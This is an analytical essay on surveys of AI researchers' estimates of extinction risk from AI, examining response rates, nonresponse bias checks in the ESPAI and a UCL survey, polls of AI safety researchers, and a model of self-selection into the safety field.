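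Their sampling frame was much broader than the ESPAI's. They collected 43,325 articles posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in the fields of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. Those articles had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed a random 99,516 of them in June 2024, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

The paper's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses after checking for completion and consent. In the 2023 ESPAI, 2,650 people finished, or 14.4% of those with working addresses. By this measure, an ESPAI invitation was nearly three times as likely to produce a completed survey. Payment may explain part of the difference, as may the age of the UCL team's list, which included some authors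 who had posted their papers four years earlier.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
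| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints over four years | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 5,318 finished | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |

The two surveys also define a researcher differently. ESPAI invited only people who had published a peer-reviewed paper at a selective venue in the past year. The UCL list covered anyone with a relevant preprint, including scientists from other fields who had applied AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and another fifth said it somewhat does. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

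Only 3% of the 3,718 people who answered the open question named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

The 3% depends somewhat on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% of respondents were in a separate category for worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems act as people intend. Some of them may have meant a takeover by AI, and others a misbehaving chatbot. Since one answer could fall into as many as three categories, the two together cover at most about 7% of respondents. A few of the answers under malicious use may also have concerned disasters such as an engineered plague. Even on a generous reading, only a small minority named catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as their main worry.

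### Why a top worry is not a probability

The finding that 3% of researchers named existential risk is compatible with an ESPAI in which roughly half gave it at least a 10% chance, and both results could be true of the same people.

When researchers name one worry about AI in a survey, the share who name a risk can't be converted into a probability of that risk, or even into an upper limit on it. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance of widespread AI misinformation at 95%. All of them might name misinformation because it is nearly certain and already happening, so 0% would name extinction even though each gives it a 5% chance. Another 100 researchers who put extinction at only 1% might all name it if they care mainly about the number of lives at stake.

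How much someone worries about a risk depends on how likely, severe and near they think it is, and on whether they feel able to do anything about it. An open question also picks up whatever comes to mind first. When only one answer is allowed, the results don't distinguish someone whose second-greatest fear is extinction from someone who thinks the idea is ridiculous.

The ESPAI measured concern as well as probability. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Respondents to this survey also worried more about misinformation than about an AI catastrophe, but they still gave extinction a median probability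 of 5% or 10%.

Researchers who are optimistic about AI overall can still see a sizeable risk. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the ESPAI, 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

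The UCL result is good evidence that AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but it isn't evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the UCL team, answers its own title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, since a person can be seriously concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. The article is more convincing when it values the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk rather than as predictions.

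The team's complaint that probability surveys hide uncertainty seems only partly right. A median reported alone does hide it, but the full ESPAI results show it, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The open question, by contrast, gives no information about how sure anyone is.

### The survey reported in November 2026

Unlike the earlier surveys, the newer one that Sandle covered on 7 November 2026 measures what researchers want done. Sandle presents the majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI (the most advanced systems) as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

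How far the result applies to AI researchers in general depends on who was invited and how many replied. If 55% of respondents supported a slowdown, but supporters were 1.22 times as likely to reply as everyone else, supporters would make up only half of the population. At any higher ratio, they would be a minority. If 60% of respondents supported a slowdown, the ratio would have to be 1.5 for supporters to make up half. The subject line of the invitation email alone could produce ratios of that size.

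In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents preferred faster progress, 35% preferred slower progress, and 27% were content with the current speed. The answer options didn't include stopping.

Support for a slowdown is also weak evidence of anyone's probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts it at 1% might want to slow down because the stakes are so high or because they worry about jobs, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they think less careful developers would take the lead. The November result therefore can't be included in an envelope of probability estimates.

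### Does publishing make someone an expert on catastrophe?

The strongest practical argument for surveying published authors is that anyone can check the list. Conference proceedings are public, so a critic can rebuild the ESPAI's sampling frame and see who was missing. The organisers can choose the venues, but they can't leave out a particular author for being too calm or too alarmed. They can also use the same rule every year, which makes it possible to compare rounds.

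Views on extinction probably have little influence on whether a reviewer accepts a paper about image recognition, so self-selection is weaker among published researchers than among people who took up safety work because they were worried. Some self-selection remains, because someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity may avoid a career spent improving it. People whose careers depend on a technology also have reasons to think well of it, and O’Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. Both effects would make published researchers less worried than an otherwise similar group of people, which is the reverse of the bias that critics of the ESPAI usually suspect.

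The case for researchers' knowledge is weaker, because technical work helps them judge what machines may soon be able to do, but not how companies, armies and governments will use those machines. In the ESPAI, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Even if they are right, they may have no special insight into how institutions would respond to a dangerous system.

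Even on questions closer to their own work, researchers' forecasts shift with the wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the dates should be close together. The forecasts also differed when some respondents named the year in which a given probability would be reached and others gave the probability for a given year. The first group's forecast for machines that beat people at every task was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues accept this as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, but point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good. Averaging helps when errors are independent, but it would not remove a mistake that the whole field shares.

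Publication is also a loose test of experience. A student who was one of several authors on a single paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. This suggests that activists didn't fill the sample, but also that most of the probabilities came from people who hadn't given the subject much thought. Seniority had little effect on the estimates, which suggests that technical experience alone doesn't lead researchers towards a particular answer.

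Surveys of published researchers also miss many of the engineers who build the largest models, because those engineers do not publish, and some of what they know about the models never becomes public. The UCL team used preprints partly to reach more people outside universities, yet only 23% of its respondents worked in industry or government. There is some evidence that people in industry and academia think differently, at least about policy. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were even more likely than the public to want the creator's explicit permission.

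People who are not on the list are missing in the same way as people who do not reply, so the formula for nonresponse bias can also give a rough idea of how much their absence matters. Suppose unpublished industry staff make up a quarter of people with relevant technical knowledge, and 60% of them put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 40% of published authors. The share for everyone would be 45%, so a perfect survey of authors would be five points too low. If only 20% of industry staff held that view, it would be five points too high. The omitted group would have to be large and hold very different opinions to change the overall result much.

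Other disciplines are almost entirely missing, though the best available comparison suggests that adding some of them would not change the median much. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2% to extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for the AI specialists. The plausible ranges around these medians, 1% to 4% and 0.5% to 10%, overlap heavily. But those specialists had chosen to join a tournament about threats to human survival, so they may differ from colleagues who would not have joined. In a separate 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. This result is hard to interpret because only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part,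 and "plausible" could have meant 1% to one respondent and 30% to another.

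## Tests for nonresponse bias in the AI surveys

The ESPAI team has done more about nonresponse than most people who survey AI researchers. It kept the subject of risk out of its invitations, counted dropouts, looked up people who hadn't replied, and checked whether its results depended on respondents with a strong interest in AI's effects. Grace thinks that extra participation by concerned researchers probably didn't inflate the risk estimates much. The checks are good evidence of this for committed activists, but weaker evidence for ordinary researchers with a slightly gloomy outlook, who may have been somewhat more willing to respond than their colleagues. Correcting for a fairly small difference of that kind would lower the survey's best-known figure, the 5% median.

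### What the invitation gave away

The 2023 email described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients who didn't know the survey asked about extinction couldn't have decided whether to open it based on their views about extinction. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes.

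The concealment was only partial. The email named some of the senders and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press coverage. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who followed the links or remembered the coverage could have guessed more about the content. Grace replies that the linked pages don't feature extinction prominently. The abstract of the 2016 paper, for instance, is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. But some people in AI safety clearly knew what the survey was, because a handful wrote to the team to check that safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

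It is hard to tell how many invitees recognised the senders. In the 2024 round, four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their written answers, and two of them said they knew of her. Four is a minimum, because most people who recognise a sender have no reason to say so. The pattern of answers is better evidence of whether recognition biased the results. The median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown. Researchers who studied in Asia should also be less likely to recognise the senders than those who studied in the United States, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, at 10% against 5% for North America.

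In 2022 Grace sent the invitation under different names and logos, including those of the University of Oxford, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Some emails carried no logo. Before reminders, every combination of logos drew replies from 8% to 9% of invitees. Response rates varied more with the named affiliations. Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, which Grace attributes to noise. She doesn't present this as a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and so changed other parts of the email at the same time, sent small batches one after another, and concentrated on whatever seemed to work.

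Even a careful version of this trial would have missed an important kind of bias. If, for every thousand invitations, a logo associated with AI risk attracted 20 extra worried researchers and put off 20 sceptics, the sample would become more worried but the response rate would stay the same. To detect this, the team would have to compare the probabilities people gave under each logo, which takes far more replies than a few small batches provide.

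### Who dropped out and who never started

AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and about 95% of the 2023 respondents reached the end of the survey. Grace argues that if many researchers had disliked questions about extinction enough to avoid the survey, many others would have quit when they reached those questions, but few did.

She also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least concerned people in the sample. The true medians would then be at the respondents' 47.5th percentile for the general question and the 45th for the extinction questions. The answer at both points is still 5%.

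That more or less rules out item nonresponse as an explanation for the median. It is weaker evidence about people who never started the survey, because someone halfway through was only minutes away from $50. A researcher might have put up with an irritating question for the money but ignored the email if it had mentioned extinction. Respondents also couldn't skip the general question about long-run outcomes, so those who thought it unanswerable had to enter numbers or abandon the survey.

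About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If the 2,778 respondents were the other 85%, roughly 490 people did this. Grace considers the possible bias small, because these people could see only three pages before the software required an answer, and extinction first came up on the third. In the most extreme case, where all 490 would have put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. Most of the 490 were probably busy, but some people do decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the survey's perspective, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and then declined to take part.

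In the 2023 survey, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) answered a question about the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the question. Some critics have also claimed that only a handful of respondents answered, perhaps because the version that asked about the next 100 years received only 655 answers.

Respondents were assigned to versions at random, so the smaller numbers add sampling error but no bias. For a percentage based on 655 people, that error is about plus or minus four points. The complaint was slightly stronger in 2022, when 149 people answered one version and 162 another, and the error was about eight points. Even so, the medians that year were 5% and 10%, the same as in 2023.

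### Looking up the people who didn't reply

Most expert surveys have nothing to compare their respondents with. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and left the results unweighted because no definitive figures exist for the makeup of that population. The ESPAI team could compare respondents with nonrespondents because it had a name and at least one publication for everyone it invited. It took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and searched public sources for their gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer.

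| Group | Chance of replying, relative to the average invitee | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Median for extinction 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme in both directions |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Seniority made little difference to estimates of a very bad outcome |
| Studied in Asia | 84% | Median for extinction 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe |

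The peer-reviewed version of the paper says that most groups responded at similar rates. That seems to understate the differences. If a quarter of the people on the list worked in industry, everyone else was nearly twice as likely to reply as people in industry. The figures are also rough. If women made up a tenth of the list, a relative rate of 66% corresponds to only about 24 women among the 369 respondents the team looked up, so the true relative rate could be anywhere from about 45% to almost 100%.

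These differences have little effect on the results, however. Suppose women would average 4% and men 10% on a question about catastrophe. With women making up a tenth of the population and responding at two-thirds of the usual rate, the survey's mean would be only 0.2 percentage points too high. Correcting for the shortage of respondents who studied in Asia would instead raise the overall estimate.

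*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in an earlier survey, conducted in 2019. In a regression that considered several characteristics at once, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work in universities. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the ESPAI invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that junior people with less email would be more likely to reply. Both regression results fit her guess, but seniority hardly affected the ESPAI's estimates.

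Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of response bias, but only 373 of their 608 respondents answered the question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Among those who answered, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The ESPAI largely avoided this problem of missing answers. A technical error left some questions out of part of Zhang and colleagues' survey, which may explain some of the gap. The rest would be item nonresponse, and there could be enough of it to affect the median.

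All these comparisons have the same weakness as weighting. They assume that the women who replied think like the women who didn't, and researchers can't check this from public profiles, which don't include people's views on extinction.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and 84 replied. The researchers already had the 2016 answers of everyone in this group, including the 268 who did not reply. They used these records to compare demographics, and found that 29% of the nonrespondents and 14% of the respondents had studied in Asia. Comparing the two groups' 2016 probabilities of a very bad outcome would test much more directly whether worried people are more likely to reply. The comparison would still miss people who refuse every survey, because everyone in the group had already answered one.

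### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

The ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. The two lowest options were "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it) and "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). The 621 people who chose one of these gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

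The best evidence against the claim that activists produced the 5% median comes from leaving out everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought. Activists have, almost by definition, thought about it, so this should exclude nearly all of them. If they had been holding the median up, it would have dropped. The other checks only suggest that activists were not much more likely to reply than anyone else, but this one works even if they were ten times as likely to reply, because it leaves out their answers.

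Grace's other argument about activists relies on their numbers. She treats the tenth of respondents who had given the subject "a great deal" of thought as a rough upper limit on the AI safety community's share of the sample. If all of them were activists with estimates above the median, removing them would move the median to about the original respondents' 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5% by her worst-case calculation.

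The subgroup result is much less informative about estimates other than the median. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, so they may well raise the mean and the share of high answers. The size of this effect is unclear because the preprint contradicts itself. One table shows that 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but another puts the group's median for that outcome at 5%, which would mean that at least half of them answered 5% or less.

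The result also doesn't rule out bias among the people who hadn't thought about the subject. Two researchers might never have considered whether AI could end humanity. One finds talk about the future of AI tiresome, deletes the email, and would have answered 0%. The other enjoys speculating, opens the survey, and guesses 5% when asked about extinction. Both would have ticked "very little". If there are many such pairs, the low-thought group's median is too high, for reasons unrelated to activism.

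Grace replies that people are unlikely to decide whether to take a 15-minute survey based on a topic they have barely thought about. This is persuasive for views on extinction itself, but less so for broader attitudes, such as a taste for speculation or impatience with hype, which could affect both how people respond to an email about the future of AI and the probability they later give. Comparing engaged with unengaged respondents can't detect this effect, because both groups agreed to take part.

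### What people who refuse have said

Researchers have occasionally tried asking nonrespondents directly. The fullest attempt is in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which reports a survey from 2012–13. Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences they drew on. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures.

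Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or a confused idea, had not answered their survey for that reason. They picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI sooner than their group's mean and median. The one conference participant expected it sooner than that group's mean but later than its median.

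The follow-up found no evidence that nonrespondents expect AI to arrive later. The researchers conceded that the sample was too small for confidence, but it was too small for any conclusion. Only three of the 28 people targeted gave in and replied (11%, compared with 31% in the original survey), and they are probably not typical of the 25 who didn't. The comparison also covered only dates, not whether nonrespondents see less risk.

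The four original groups provide more suggestive evidence of bias. Their response rates were 65% for the general-intelligence conferences, 49% for the philosophy conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek AI association. Their average probabilities of existential catastrophe fall in the same order, from 24% to 6%. Müller and Bostrom link the high response rates to conference participants knowing who was writing to them. An interest in human-level AI could also explain both the replies and the higher estimates. Four groups are too few to separate these explanations, but they show that in this field the groups most willing to reply can also be the most concerned about the outcome. The pattern also suggests that the senders' identity matters more than Grace's logo trials indicate.

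The 2024 ESPAI invitation included a link for people to say quickly why they didn't want to take part. Out of tens of thousands of invitees, 12 used it. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace points out that even an innocent explanation can hide bias, since someone who has no time for the survey might have found time if they had been more worried. The 2024 results, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from fewer people than the 2023 round, so nonrespondents matter at least as much for them.

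Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions. She expects the effect to be small, and a rough calculation mostly supports this. If 10% of the 2023 nonrespondents were principled refusers who would have answered 0%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who replied, the share who put an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. If principled refusers were instead 17% of nonrespondents, matching the two in 12 from the refusal link, the share would be just under 50% and the median would fall below 5%. That 17% is based on only 12 explanations, all from people willing to give one, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

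People's opinions also don't fully determine whether they refuse to take a survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. He thinks such talk distracts from more urgent problems. He had taken the survey and regretted it only afterwards, so the sample includes at least one of its critics. His complaint is mainly about what the numbers mean, and would apply even if every invitee had replied.

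### The argument over a 15% response rate

The most detailed public argument about the survey's response rate took place in January 2024, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. A commenter who had run surveys doubted that a 15% response rate was enough to judge researchers in general. She suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open the survey. She also pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%.

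Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked her how large she thought the bias might be. He estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 20%, rather than the 40% or so in the survey. He found a threefold ratio implausible and said that even a twofold one would surprise him, because the survey was presented as being about progress in AI, so opinions about risk should have only a weak effect on who replied. If such a loosely related opinion could double someone's chance of replying, he argued, dozens of other opinions and circumstances should have equally large effects, which can't all be true at once. He noted that the largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were ratios of around 1.5, and suggested that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

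The demographic ratios are a sensible starting point for estimating how much someone's attitude to the subject affects replying, but they don't set an upper limit. They measure the effects of employer and gender, and attitude could matter more or less than either. Falling below medical journals' response-rate thresholds doesn't establish that the bias is large, since response rates predict bias only weakly. A ratio anywhere from perhaps 1 to 2 is plausible, with little evidence to narrow the range.

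Christiano's calculation concerned the share of people at 10% or above. The median, which newspapers quote far more often, is easier to shift. On the general question, at least 64% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, 58% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. These shares can be used to calculate how strong selection would have to be to lower the median.

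| If these people were likelier to reply | Ratio needed | Effect on the population median |
|---|---|---|
| Those who answer 5% or more | 1.4 | Falls below 5% |
| Those who answer 10% or more | 1.7 | Falls below 5% |
| Those who answer more than 0% | At least 1.8 | Falls to 0% |

A ratio of 1.5, which Christiano found believable, would take the median below 5% if the difference in willingness to reply began at 5%, but not if it began at 10%. The recurrence of 5% across years and subgroups is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of those samples consist of people who replied and could share the same bias. A true median of 2% or 3% would be compatible with everything the team has found.

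Less worried people could instead have been more likely to reply, perhaps because they enjoy thinking about where their field is heading. The true figures would then be higher than the published ones. None of the checks rules this out either.

Christiano also argued that nonresponse distorts comparisons less, such as which risks worry researchers most or how their views change over time. This is right as long as the same kinds of people keep replying. He thought a bigger problem was that most respondents hadn't considered the subject seriously, which would remain a problem even if everyone replied.

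Scientific American also raised a concern about funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and she says this would be an odd way to spend it if her team were trying to create that bias. The source of the funding matters for nonresponse if invitees know about it and stay away because of it, but there are no data on whether they do.

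Some of the criticism applies more strongly to other surveys. Grace notes that the University College London (UCL) team, which had a lower response rate, doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. Someone who rejects the ESPAI because 85% of invitees didn't reply can't consistently rely on the UCL survey as evidence of researchers' views.

### A study that would settle more

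Both sides of the forum argument ended up with similar proposals to invite fewer people and try much harder to get each of them to respond. The critic suggested offering $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers. At a 30% response rate, that would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 it takes to pay 2,778 people $50 each. Grace says her team could still pay some respondents far more than $50.

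A 30% response rate would still be too low to put any limit on the median. The same money would be better spent offering $500 each to 400 researchers chosen at random. If 70% accepted, the study would cost $140,000 and produce 280 answers. The margin of sampling error on a share of 38% would rise from about two points to about six, but the range that allows for any possible views among nonrespondents would shrink from 6–91% to 27–57%. The population median would have to lie between the respondents' 29th and 71st percentiles, whatever the 120 nonrespondents thought.

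Money alone may not raise the response rate to 70%. The 2023 team tested its $50 offer on a pilot group, which replied at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing. But Grace told the critic that when she had tried $100 the year before, it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. A large sum from a stranger may look like a scam, and well-paid industry researchers may not care about the money. The study would therefore need to assign several amounts at random and also follow up in other ways. The main group in 2023 had only nine days to respond. Researchers running a smaller study could keep it open for months, telephone people, approach them at conferences, and offer the most reluctant a version with two questions.

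It should also record how much effort it took to get each answer. In the 2022 round, reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% to 17%, so about half the respondents had ignored the first email. If 40% of those who answer immediately put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 34% of those who need reminders and 28% of those who agree only for $500, the trend would suggest that people who never reply are less worried still. If all three groups gave about the same answers, a large bias would be much less plausible, although the people who never reply could still differ from everyone else.

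A cheaper version would start with an ordinary survey and follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose 15% reply at first, and 38% of them put the risk at 10% or more. The team then samples 300 nonrespondents and persuades 60% of them to answer, and 25% of those put the risk at 10% or more. If those who answered are typical of all nonrespondents, the share for everyone invited is 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 52%, because the 40% of the sample who still didn't answer represent about a third of everyone invited.

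The team could also test the invitation, at almost no cost, by sending half of the invitees the usual email about progress in AI and the other half one that openly mentions the risk of human extinction. If the second group of respondents gave much higher or lower probabilities, that would show that the topic affects who replies, and invitees' guesses about the survey's content could have distorted earlier rounds too. If the two groups gave similar answers, it would matter much less how many invitees had recognised the senders or followed the links.

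## Polls of AI safety researchers and the effect of self-selection

AI safety researchers give estimates several times higher than those of published machine-learning researchers. Some of that difference almost certainly arises because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. It is hard to say how much, because studying the risks, the influence of colleagues and career incentives could all produce the same difference.

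### Two polls from 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, or the funder Open Philanthropy. He got 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for the first question, which gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% for the second, which gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 10 percentage points higher. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

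Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put a risk like the one in his first question above 10%. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did.

Answers differed a lot between employers. The five respondents from MIRI averaged 80% on the second question, and those from OpenAI about 21%. Leaving out the MIRI respondents would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people Bensinger wrote to and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they don't seem to have been much more likely to reply than others.

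Another team polled safety and governance researchers at around the same time and got 75 replies. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question, yet the median was a third of his. This may be partly because the team invited people from a wider set of organisations. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may also have mattered, because respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made a low answer look normal.

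Two polls of "AI safety researchers", taken at most a few months apart, produced estimates that differed threefold. MIRI respondents alone can't explain the difference, because Bensinger's respondents from the other named organisations still had a median estimate of 26%. The result depends a lot on how pollsters define the field and write the answer options.

### The poll of safety leaders in February 2026

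The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and later published results from 59 people. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

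An estimate appeared in those results only if the organisers invited the person, the person answered, and the person agreed to publication. The invitation probably had the strongest selection effect, since few people who think existential risk is negligible come to lead an organisation devoted to it. The need for consent could have biased the results in either direction, because someone at 90% might worry about sounding like a crank and someone at 2% might worry about looking out of place among colleagues. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

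One critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreement with a single cluster of ideas, which he guessed covers about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The guests then received memos by central members of that cluster, took the poll, and saw the results presented as agreement among the field's leaders. His main example was the guests' support for more work on AI-assisted seizures of power, a cause that several widely read memos promoted.

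An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects people who care about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention, and many attendees had probably taken the poll before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organiser also said the main lesson of the poll was how widely the leaders disagreed.

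That is a reasonable answer about the memos, but it does little to answer the complaint about the guest list. Other commenters named MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers as camps outside the main cluster, and one attendee thought only about half of the camps they named were decently represented. A broader list might not have lowered the median, because although more academics would probably have lowered it, more guests from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised it.

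The guests also shared beliefs that lead to high estimates. When asked by what year there would be an even chance of AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036. A person who expects such AI in a hundred years has less reason to take up safety work now. Someone who worries mainly about present harms, such as biased software, is more likely to join the separate field of AI ethics. Within the poll, people who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The group already agreed on the next decade or so, and such a narrow range of forecasts tends to weaken a correlation.

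### How entry alone can raise the median

A simple model shows how much self-selection alone could raise specialists' estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In the model, 1,000 researchers have fixed opinions, and each enters safety work with a probability equal to their own estimate.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Researchers | Chance of entering | Expected entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 520 | 1% | 5.2 |
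| 5% | 280 | 5% | 14 |
| 20% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.4% on average | 74.2 |

The median estimate in the whole population is 1% and the mean is 7.4%. Among the roughly 74 entrants, the median is 20% and the mean is 26%. This difference comes entirely from who enters, because nobody in the model changes their mind or exaggerates. Even a poll that every entrant answered would find a median twenty times the population's.

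With $p$ for a person's estimate, $\mu$ for its mean in the population and $\sigma^2$ for its variance, the entrants' mean is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

This is the formula for nonresponse bias, with entering the field in place of replying to a survey. Because each person's chance of entering equals their estimate, the covariance between the two is the variance of the estimates. Here the second term adds 18.5 points to the population's average of 7.4%. If everyone's chance of entering were a tenth as large, the field would have about seven people instead of 74, but its expected make-up would be the same. The bias depends on how steeply the chance of entering rises with concern, in relative terms, and on how much people disagreed to begin with.

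The model makes a strong assumption about how steeply entry into the field rises with a person's estimate. People whose estimate is 10% or above are over 11 times as likely to enter as people below it, whereas a ratio of 1 to 2 seemed plausible for who answers the ESPAI. A much larger ratio is believable for careers, because a career takes years and the questionnaire takes 16 minutes, but nobody has measured it. If entry rose only with the square root of the estimate, so that someone at 20% was twice as likely to enter as someone at 5%, the entrants' median would be 5% and their mean 16%.

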